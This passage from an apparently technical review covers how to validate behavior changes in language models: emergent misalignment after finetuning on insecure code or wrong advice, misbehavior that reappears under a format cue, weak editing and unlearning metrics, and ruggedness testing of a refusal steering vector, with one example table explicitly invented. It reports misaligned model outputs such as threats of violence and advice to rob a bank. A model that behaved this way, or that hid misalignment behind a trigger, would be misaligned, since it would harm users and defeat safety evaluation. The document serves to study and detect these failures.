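The measured misalignment rate also depends on the scoring. In most of these studies, a judge model rates each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules for scores exactly on a threshold, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

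Gupta and colleagues also finetuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on strange but harmless material. The model gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular opinions about art and design, and 4.5% of the time after training on scatological text. A misalignment rate of a few percent may therefore be a general effect of unusual training data. To check for this, a developer needs a harmless control dataset that is as unusual as the real one.

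### Differences between models and training runs

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, one model's completion described ending the friendship, whereas the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

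They finetuned each open model on both kinds of code, then repeated the training with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much less aligned each model was after finetuning on insecure code than on secure code, for the five models with a significant loss of alignment in at least one run.

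| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base model | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3, base model | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

For three of these models, the verdict differed between runs, so a single run would be poor evidence about a recipe that other people will use.

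The larger models in this study tended to show more damage, with a correlation of 0.67. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship between size and damage among eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the most affected model had 14 billion. A model that stays aligned after training on one dataset may become misaligned after training on another. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned.

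OpenAI researchers confirmed that the effect extends beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with three training runs for each dataset. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a model for wrong answers instead of showing it examples.

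### What a single score leaves out

Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, with 3,202 test items. They finetuned eight models on 13 datasets and removed any test item on the same subject as the training data. They then calculated the change in each behavior as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

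Here r is the rate of misbehavior before finetuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. If deception rises from 60% to 77%, Δ is 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43. The same 17-point rise from a baseline of zero would give a Δ of only 0.17, so a report should include the raw rates too.

Averaged over the eight models, finetuning on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on the eight standard questions but a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination. Finetuning on one set of wrong mathematics answers also gave a score of 0.00 on those questions, with a Δ of 0.31 for deception. Among pairs of finetuned models with identical scores on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. The standard questions were a fair measure of how much a model had changed overall, but they were poor at identifying which behaviors had changed.

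One model, Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters, barely changed on any dataset. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the finetuning method, which trains small added matrices, could not affect an important part of this model's unusual design. If so, the result is weak evidence that the model resists harmful training.

### Stopping the training early

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one with no statistically significant loss of alignment. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. They conclude that developers can usually avoid misalignment by stopping training early.

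The evidence is weaker than this suggests. A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the loss is acceptably small, which is why the US Pharmacopeia rejected nonsignificance as a criterion for chemical methods. Under adversarial prompts, the early copy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained one. For reckless medical advice, no early copy had learned 90% of the task with its alignment intact. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned.

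Of 15 runs in which training on insecure code damaged general alignment or truthfulness, only five showed damage to both. Someone who tests only one of these to decide when to stop training could easily miss damage to the other.

### Methods that limit unwanted generalization

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways for a company to let customers finetune its model without making the model broadly misaligned. Four of them worked to some extent:

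- *A KL penalty* discourages training from changing the model's output probabilities.
- *A persona vector* pushes the activations towards "evil" during training, so that the weights don't have to move that way. The developer removes the vector afterwards.
- *An inoculation prompt* tells the model during training that it is evil, so that it may learn to misbehave only when it receives that instruction.
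- *Selected harmless examples* make up an extra 5% of the training data. The researchers chose examples that misaligned models found much less probable than the original model did.

In the table below, the first two columns average the results for bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The last column gives accuracy after training on a harmless task in which arithmetic symbols swap meanings.

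| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained subject | Altered arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated the broad misalignment but also prevented the model from learning the altered arithmetic. It did not cause this problem on questions in Faroese, so testing only one of these harmless tasks would have been misleading. The persona vector appeared harmless in earlier tests, but when the researchers used it while rewarding a smaller model for correct mathematics, accuracy was 38%, compared with 91% without the vector.

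The selected examples did best overall. In an early version, however, the selection procedure favored refusals, and training on them made more of the model's answers to general questions incoherent. Removing the refusals reduced the problem. Most of these results, including all those in the table, come from single training runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Misbehavior that depends on a cue

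Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such methods remove misalignment or only make it harder to find. They finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time.

The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. The rate rose to 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. The questions were still unrelated to programming, and the only change was a requested format that resembled the training data.

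Training on good examples afterwards worked better, but did not remove the misalignment completely. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment on their test. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000. With the coding format, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it. The original model gave none. At that rate, a test with 100 answers would turn up no misaligned ones about two times in three.

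One of the original controls also produced misaligned answers under some prompts. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code written for legitimate purposes answered the standard questions normally. When the questions included a similar mention of preparing a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, averaged over seven training runs. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

Inoculation prompts had the same weakness, and the results varied widely between runs. In one experiment, the training data contained clues that led GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's identity. An inoculation prompt about roleplaying suppressed this in nine of ten runs when the model was tested without a system prompt. When the system prompt only asked for funny roleplaying, some of those nine models never claimed to be Hitler, but others did up to 90% of the time.

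*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested adding self-reports, examples in which a model answers questions about itself, to the training data. For GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, this reduced misalignment more than harmless examples or an inoculation prompt did. Combined with an inoculation prompt, it also reduced misbehavior in response to similar prompts. The largest set of self-reports increased the number of training examples by 50%.

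### Neighboring facts

Researchers usually score a model edit on three measures. *Efficacy*, also called reliability, is how often the edited model gives the new answer. *Generalization* is how often it does so when the question is reworded. *Locality* is how well the edit leaves other knowledge unchanged.

The neighborhood test checks whether an edit to one subject changes the model's answers about related subjects, such as Watts Humphrey's colleague Mike after an edit to Humphrey's employer. After an edit that changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, it checks whether the model still rates French as more likely than English for other French speakers, such as Montesquieu. The well-known editing methods ROME, which changes one layer, and MEMIT, which spreads the change over several, both did well on this test.

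In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) changed the test only by putting the edited fact before each question. The model first read that Darrieux's mother tongue was English, then had to complete the sentence about Montesquieu. The table gives the share of correct preferences for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

| Version of the model | Original test | Edited fact in front |
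|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Finetuning of one layer | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The harder prompts also confused the unedited model, so the edit caused only part of the drop. A fairer measure is the gap between the edited and unedited models on the same test. This gap grew from 0.04 to 0.30 for ROME and from 0.04 to 0.09 for finetuning. MEMIT did best on the original test, but finetuning did best on the new one. The new test is realistic, because people often mention one subject and then ask about another.

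### The conditions that inflated editing scores

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, whereas earlier evaluations had reported efficacy scores of about 96%.

Differences in the questions explained little of this gap. The usual evaluation made the task easier in four ways, and Yang, Sun and colleagues measured the effect of each on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each row below keeps the changes in the rows above it. The WISE method stores edits in an added memory.

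| Test condition | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual evaluation | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Add ordinary task instructions to the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Stop supplying the correct words so far | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Judge the whole answer, with no credit for matching parts | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The third row concerns teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks each prediction. If the model gets the first word wrong, the evaluator still supplies the correct one before the next prediction. The last row concerns answers that begin correctly and then go wrong. One edited model gave the right date for April Fools' Day but added that it ended at noon the next day. The usual evaluation cut answers off at the length of the correct one, so it left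 out a mistake that a real user would see.

Single edits did little damage to unrelated knowledge. The researchers then made 1,000 edits in sequence, as a company correcting errors over time might do. Average efficacy fell to 9.3%, and the models answered only 21.3% of unrelated questions correctly. One method, GRACE, preserved all the unrelated answers, but at most 2.2% of its edits worked. As with weak steering, a perfect locality score can mean that the intervention did very little.

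Liu and colleagues found that teacher forcing also distorts locality scores. An unedited model predicted 40.6% of answer tokens correctly for questions it could answer and 37.6% for questions it couldn't, a gap too small for the score to reliably detect lost knowledge.

Liu and colleagues also tested locality metrics by varying λ, the weight given to protecting other facts during an edit. A good metric should improve as λ increases, but the usual metrics tracked λ only weakly. Comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit tracked it much more closely. Chemists run a similar check when they confirm that a signal rises with the concentration of the analyte.

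### Whether unlearning lasts

Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge or a capability, but a model that stops giving an answer may still contain the information. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which rewording the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics themselves. They trained 30 small models with facts about fictitious authors, which no model could have learned elsewhere, and 30 without those facts. This gave them samples with a known true value, which evaluators of over-refusal lack. For each of 12 metrics, they calculated the chance that a model with the knowledge would score higher than a model without it. That chance would be 0.5 for a useless metric and 1 for a perfect one.

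They then ran two further tests on about 400 unlearned models. In the first, they compressed each model to four bits per weight, a common way to reduce running costs. In the second, they trained the models further and compared how quickly they regained the knowledge with how quickly a model learned it for the first time. In both tests, a score of 1 means that the metric's result remained valid.

| Metric | Detects knowledge | Holds after compression | Holds after further training |
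|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap with the correct answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| One membership inference test | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength measures how much of a text a model must be given before it can complete the rest. The truth ratio compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. Membership inference estimates whether a text was in the training data. It detected knowledge very well in the first test, but its evidence of removal often disappeared after the model was compressed, even though compression adds no knowledge.

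A low score in the last two columns could mean that the metric is poor or that the unlearning was shallow. Either way, the original measurement didn't justify the claim that the knowledge was gone. The further training was harsher than ordinary finetuning because it was meant to bring the knowledge back, so it can't show how often removal fails when nobody is trying to undo it. The models had only one billion parameters, and dangerous knowledge about subjects such as biology is harder to separate from useful knowledge than facts about invented authors.

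Unlearning can also fail by removing too much. On a scale where higher scores mean less remaining knowledge, a model that had never seen the facts scored 0.31, while a model treated with one unlearning method scored 0.97. The treated model's unusual behavior could reveal that something had been removed. An acceptance criterion for unlearning therefore needs an upper and a lower limit, like a recovery range of 98% to 102% in a drug assay.

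Repairs to a misaligned model may also be temporary. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on differences in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which misalignment held back by a KL penalty spread after only a little training without the penalty.

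A validation result therefore applies to one set of weights. If a developer validates a model and then compresses it, the compressed version needs its own tests. The model also needs to be revalidated after later finetuning, even if the finetuning has an unrelated purpose.

### Moving the test away from the training data

These interventions passed when the test resembled the data or conditions used to make the change. They failed when researchers asked about a different subject, put other text before the question, let the model answer freely or altered the weights again. A larger test of the original kind would only have measured more precisely how well the interventions worked under conditions like those used to make them.

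Changing the subject and the format together can hide a failure. The models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations behaved well on general questions in a normal format, but failed when a new subject appeared in a familiar format. A developer should therefore vary the subject and the format separately.

Suppose a finetune against over-refusal uses only training examples that ask about weapons and begin with "For a play I'm writing". A test set drawn from the same source would contain more questions about prop weapons, and a public safety benchmark would contain harmful requests without the opening phrase. Neither would include a request for help with fraud that begins with that phrase, but the experiments with insecure code suggest testing such requests first.

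## Ruggedness tests: the effect of small changes in conditions

After validating a steering vector, a developer may compress the model, reword the system prompt or move to different software. Any of these changes could alter how often the model refuses, even though the vector stays the same. A Youden-style ruggedness test can show which changes matter.

The 2012 edition of ASTM International's standard for ruggedness tests gives the example of a method for measuring the temperature at which a nickel-titanium alloy transforms. The method let analysts bend the sample to any strain from 2% to 4%. In a ruggedness test, going from one end of that range to the other shifted the measured temperature by 14.8°C, and ASTM later narrowed the range to between 2% and 2.5%.

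### Seven factors in eight runs

Youden's design is a Plackett–Burman design. Each factor has two settings, marked − and +. The example below applies the design to a steering vector meant to reduce over-refusal, and all its results are invented.

| | Factor | − | + |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Numerical precision of the weights | 16 bits | 4 bits |
| B | System prompt | Original | Reworded |
| C | Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |
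| D | Chat template | Current | Previous version |
| E | Conversation length | First message | After ten messages |
| F | Language | English | Spanish |
| G | Serving software | Program 1 | Program 2 |

The sampling temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. The chat template is the fixed markup that separates the user's words from the model's, and the serving software runs the model and returns its replies.

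In each run, the developer sends the steered model 500 harmless requests that contain alarming words and 500 harmful requests that are hard to recognize. Every run uses new requests.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| 2 | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | 10.4% | 10.6% |
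| 3 | − | − | + | + | + | − | + | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | 9.4% | 14.8% |
| 5 | − | + | − | − | + | + | + | 9.4% | 12.6% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| 7 | + | + | − | + | − | − | + | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 8 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 9.6% | 7.8% |

The effect of a factor is the average of the four runs at + minus the average of the four runs at −. For language and harmful requests:

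effect of F = (10.6 + 14.8 + 12.6 + 11.6)/4 − (8.2 + 8.0 + 8.0 + 7.8)/4 = 12.4 − 8.0 = 4.4 percentage points

The comparison is fair because the design is balanced. Among the four Spanish runs, every other factor is at + twice and at − twice, and the same is true of the four English runs. Each of the seven effects is also estimated from all eight runs. If the developer instead used the eight runs for one baseline and seven single changes, each effect would be estimated from only two runs and its standard error would be twice as large.

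ASTM recommends performing the runs in random order. Otherwise a change over time, such as an unannounced update to a hosted judge model, could coincide with one of the factors and be mistaken for its effect.

### Judging an effect against random error

When the true rate is near 10%, the result of one run with 500 independent requests has a standard error of

s = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points

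Vander Heyden and colleagues give the standard error of an effect calculated from N runs:

√(4s² / N) = √(4 × 0.0134² / 8) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

A single effect would be significant at the 5% level if it exceeded about 1.9 points. But the developer is testing 14 effects (seven factors on two outcomes), so using that threshold for each gives about an even chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of about 2.8 points corrects for this, and only the effect of language on harmful requests exceeds it.

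On these figures, the steered model answers 12.4% of harmful requests in Spanish and 8.0% in English, but refuses harmless requests at nearly the same rate in both. A developer who checked only the target behavior would conclude that the intervention worked equally well in both languages.

The steering vector may not be the cause, though. The unsteered model may also answer harmful requests more often in Spanish, so the developer should repeat the eight runs with the steering strength set to zero and subtract those effects from the ones measured with steering. The judge model may make different mistakes in Spanish, and people who read Spanish could check this by labeling a sample of the replies. If the vector is the cause, the developer can adjust it or limit the validated use to English.

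The six smaller effects on harmful requests do not show that those factors are harmless. For conversation length, the effect was 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to 3.3. Even if the observed effect were exactly zero, the developer would need about 1,730 requests per run to show that the true effect is within one point of zero.

The calculation also covers only the random variation from sampling requests and replies. According to LCGC Europe, chemists who estimate error from repeats under identical conditions usually underestimate it and so declare too many effects significant. Repeating some runs on another day, after restarting the software, would give a more realistic estimate.

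Another option is to leave some columns of the design without a factor. Any "effect" in an unused column reflects error or interactions. Vander Heyden and colleagues want at least three unused columns, so seven factors would require a 12-run design.

### The same requests or new ones

The developer could also send the same 500 requests in every run. Whether that is better depends partly on what the result is meant to describe. NIST AI 800-3, a report by the US standards agency that is summarized in NIST's *New Report* (2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

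Suppose a model always gives the same reply to the same request and refuses 50 of 500 harmless ones. Its refusal rate on that set is exactly 10%. As an estimate of the refusal rate for harmless requests in general, 10% has a standard error of 1.34 percentage points, because another 500 requests would give a somewhat different rate. NIST points out that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim about how a steered model will treat its users concerns the generalized rate.

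Reusing the same requests helps measure a change in either case, because differences in difficulty between requests cancel out. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, sent the same 400 jailbreak prompts to a Llama model and to a compressed copy. The copy refused 54 that the original had answered, and answered 13 that the original had refused. Compliance fell by 10.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.0. With a different set of 400 prompts for each version, the standard error would have been about 3.4. A developer who reuses requests has to calculate the standard error from the changes on each request, because the formula for independent sets of requests doesn't apply.

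### Interactions hidden in the main effects

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. For example, the old chat template might work well with one serving program and badly with the other. To estimate this interaction, the developer multiplies the signs in columns D and G, then compares the four runs where the product is + with the four where it is −.

In the eight-run design, the product of D and G is column F with every sign reversed. The interaction between template and software therefore comes from exactly the same comparison as the effect of language, and no analysis of these eight runs can separate them. Statisticians call such effects aliased. Two other pairs are aliased with language as well, so what the developer has really calculated is

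F − AB − CE − DG

where AB is the interaction between precision and system prompt, CE the one between temperature and conversation length, and DG the one between template and software. Each of the seven factors is mixed with three pairs in this way. The 4.4 points could be due to language, to the old template failing with one of the programs, or to some combination. An interaction can also cancel a real effect and make an important factor look harmless.

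A foldover resolves much of this. The developer performs eight more runs with every sign reversed, which changes the signs of the interactions in the formula:

F + AB + CE + DG

The average of the two results is the effect of language alone, and half the difference is the sum of the three interactions. If the second set of runs gave 3.8 points, the language effect would be 4.1 and the interactions would add up to −0.3, so language would be the cause. If it gave −4.0 points, the language effect would be 0.2 and the interactions would add up to −4.2. In that case, the developer should investigate the template and the software before retuning anything for Spanish.

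Combining the sixteen runs also reduces the standard error from 0.95 to 0.67 points. It still does not show which of the three pairs is responsible, and interactions among three factors remain mixed with the main effects.

Chemists often skip the foldover. Vander Heyden and colleagues consider two-factor interactions negligible in a robustness test, and the 2012 ASTM standard says that factors generally interact only when each has a large effect of its own. The current edition calls for additional testing whenever an interaction seems possible.

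### Choosing the settings

Vander Heyden and colleagues recommend testing settings that differ by slightly more than the variation expected when a method moves to another laboratory. What counts as a small change therefore depends on the conditions expected in use. If a column should run at 35°C but some laboratories have no oven, the test should include room temperature. By the same reasoning, a test of a model behavior intervention should include a change of language if the developer expects Spanish-speaking users.

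Comparing a setting above the normal value with one below it can hide the effect of moving away from the normal value. LCGC Europe gives the example of a detector set to the wavelength at which a substance absorbs most light. Slightly shorter and slightly longer wavelengths both weaken the signal, so comparing them with each other shows almost no effect. The same problem applies to a steering strength chosen because it gave the best result. If strength is one of the factors, the developer should compare the chosen value with a lower one, and separately with a higher one.

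When a factor is a category rather than a quantity, the result covers only the two settings tested. A result in Spanish does not show how the intervention works in Korean, just as testing two chromatography columns does not show how others perform.

Some combinations of conditions are also impossible. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compared five ways of running the same small models. Four could use identical 16-bit weights, but the fifth, the program Ollama, required a different file format. A developer who compares Ollama with another program may therefore have to treat software and weight format as a single factor.

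### How large the effects are

Compression can have a larger effect than language did in the invented example. In Kaya's experiment, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, where each weight can take only sixteen values. The compressed copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had become more reluctant to comply rather than better at recognizing harm. A Qwen model changed in the opposite direction when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. It went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, compared with 18.0% at full precision.

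However, one common 4-bit format changed neither model. To find out why, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of the same size, and the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect. Refusal therefore depended on the particular rounding errors in a file, so a test of one 4-bit file is weak evidence of how another will behave.

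The software and hardware that run the model also affect its results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points, with the same weights, prompts and sampling settings. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and number of requests handled at once. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose the most probable token.

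The scores still varied because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking and change the rest of the reply. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations was 9.2 points on a mathematics contest with 30 problems, but only 1.0 point on a larger mathematics test. Calculating in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision almost eliminated the variation.

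System prompts tend to move the target and protected behaviors together. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification. They described refusals with two numbers from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

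c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, FA is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means it refuses more of both.

The system prompts had small and inconsistent effects on d′. But all 13 models had a lower c with prompts that emphasized refusing (0.30 on average) than with prompts that emphasized answering (0.55). For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. These prompts stated different priorities, so rewording a prompt without changing its priorities would probably have less effect. A developer could calculate d′ and c for every run of a ruggedness test to see whether a change made the model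 worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or shifted it towards refusing or answering in general.

Some evidence suggests that steering still works when prompts are reworded. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) found that a vector built with one set of instructions remained about as effective on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model when the instructions were paraphrased. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that the choice of prompts had a measurable but limited influence across 36 multiple-choice datasets. Neither result concerns refusal under attack, where Goyal and Daumé found the most damage.

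Sampling adds variation even when no condition changes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds for each temperature. Depending on the model, the judge's verdict varied across the 20 replies for 18% to 28% of the prompts. At temperature zero, it still varied for 5% to 12% of them, partly because of the judge.

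Such reversals can leave the overall rate nearly unchanged. Kaya's 8-bit copies received a different verdict from the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the gains and losses nearly balanced. A ruggedness test should therefore compare rates rather than count the prompts whose verdict changed.

### Training seeds

The results of a finetune can also vary with the random seed used for training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) finetuned two small models on ordinary question-and-answer data, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

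*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributed 19% of the variation in overall jailbreak success among 150 small models to the seed of the final training stage. Damage can also appear with one seed and not another, as Schreiber and Goldstein found with insecure code.

The developer should repeat the whole design with different seeds and use the spread of the results as the estimate of error. The seed doesn't belong in one of the seven columns, because nobody needs to know whether seed 1 is better than seed 2.

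### The scorer has conditions too

The judge model, its prompt and its temperature can also vary. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much each contributes to error in the ratings. Three judges rated 141 replies as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats, giving 50,760 ratings.

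Disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for 44% of the total variance, while wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. A language model produced the wordings by paraphrasing, so instructions written by other people might differ more. The percentages also depend on the statistical model. The judges' share was 87% under an alternative model better suited to rare outcomes.

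If interactions are left out, Messing's formula for the variance of an average score is

σ²(items)/N + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(residual)/(NVR)

for N test items, V wordings and R repeats. Increasing N does nothing to the second term. If different wordings give averages with a standard deviation of 2 points and the developer uses only one wording, the standard error can't fall below 2 points, however many requests the test contains.

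In the safety ratings, the usual standard error, which ignores all this, was 43% too small. Messing estimated that using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would nearly halve the error, at nine times the cost. Running every combination would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only a further 3%.

Medical ratings show how such choices affect individual decisions. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, combined 11 models with different wordings, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 raters. Each rater assessed 189 interviews for depression, and Lin compared these ratings with the participants' own questionnaires. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%.

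Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed a median of 20% of screening decisions. Asking the model to answer as a psychiatrist changed only 7%. Running one model from a 4-bit file with different software changed a median of 21%. Lin changed the file and the software together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Using the same judge throughout a ruggedness test cancels some of this error, unless one of the factors, such as language, also affects how the judge scores.

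### Whether eight runs are enough

No published study appears to apply Youden's design, or any other fractional design, to a steering vector or to a finetune meant to change behavior. The nearest examples concern prompts and the design of new models. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 prompt components in 21 runs to demonstrate a statistical method.

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model. He trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each with two seeds, using a design that separates main effects from two-factor interactions. The main effects on the model's prediction error ranged from 0.002 to 0.098, and the largest interaction was 0.012. If the design had not separated them, interactions of this size would not have hidden the most useful changes, but they could have hidden the smallest main effects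 or been mistaken for them.

One of the five changes reduced the error by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the basic model, so someone who tested one change at a time would have kept it. Averaged over the 16 combinations, however, it had almost no effect.

Larger interactions occur between prompt instructions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. In the GPT-4o family, combining all three kinds of instruction lowered the success rate by 3 to 12 points more than their separate effects predicted. Some of the instructions were harmless or helpful on their own, which contradicts the rule that only factors with large effects interact. The newer GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern. The largest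 figure, 12.2 points, amounts to 20 problems, and each model generated only one solution per problem in each condition.

Kaya's results include an interaction that concerns refusal. Compression lowered the Llama model's compliance with jailbreaks by 10.3 points when the model began its own reply, but by only 1.3 points on the same prompts when Kaya supplied the opening "Sure, here is". Youden calculates an interaction as half the difference between the two effects, which is 4.5 points here. In the eight-run design, it would appear as a 4.5-point effect of a third factor that had no effect. Pinto's finding that the same steering strength can have very different effects in chat and in an agent is another reason to expect interactions.

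Eight runs are therefore too few to identify the cause of a change in a language model's behavior, and developers should run at least the foldover. But they rarely need to keep the number of runs so low. Vander Heyden and colleagues call designs with more than 24 experiments impractical, which makes sense when each experiment occupies an analyst and a machine. With a language model, the precision of an estimated effect depends mainly on the total number of replies, which the developer can divide among as many conditions as necessary.

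Seven factors with two settings each have 128 combinations. Instead of eight runs of 500 requests, the developer could send 32 requests under each combination, 4,096 in total. The standard error of an effect would be 0.94 points, almost the same as before, and no interaction would be mixed with a main effect. The developer would need to set up the model only four times, once for each pairing of precision and software, because the other five factors can change from one request to the next.

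Youden's design is still useful for a finetuning recipe because it needs few runs, and testing a different learning rate or mixture of examples requires another training run. Suppose that changing only the seed gives results with a standard deviation of 4 points, which is roughly what the most extreme case in Fraser and colleagues suggests. With eight training runs, the standard error of an effect would be at least 2.8 points, however many requests the developer used to test each model. Running the original design and its foldover with two seeds each would take 32 training runs and reduce that minimum to 1.4 points.

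## Comparisons between laboratories

A team that runs a ruggedness test alone can still miss an error it makes every time, such as setting a token limit that cuts off the model's longer replies. Chemists find such errors by comparing results from several laboratories.

### One method, many laboratories

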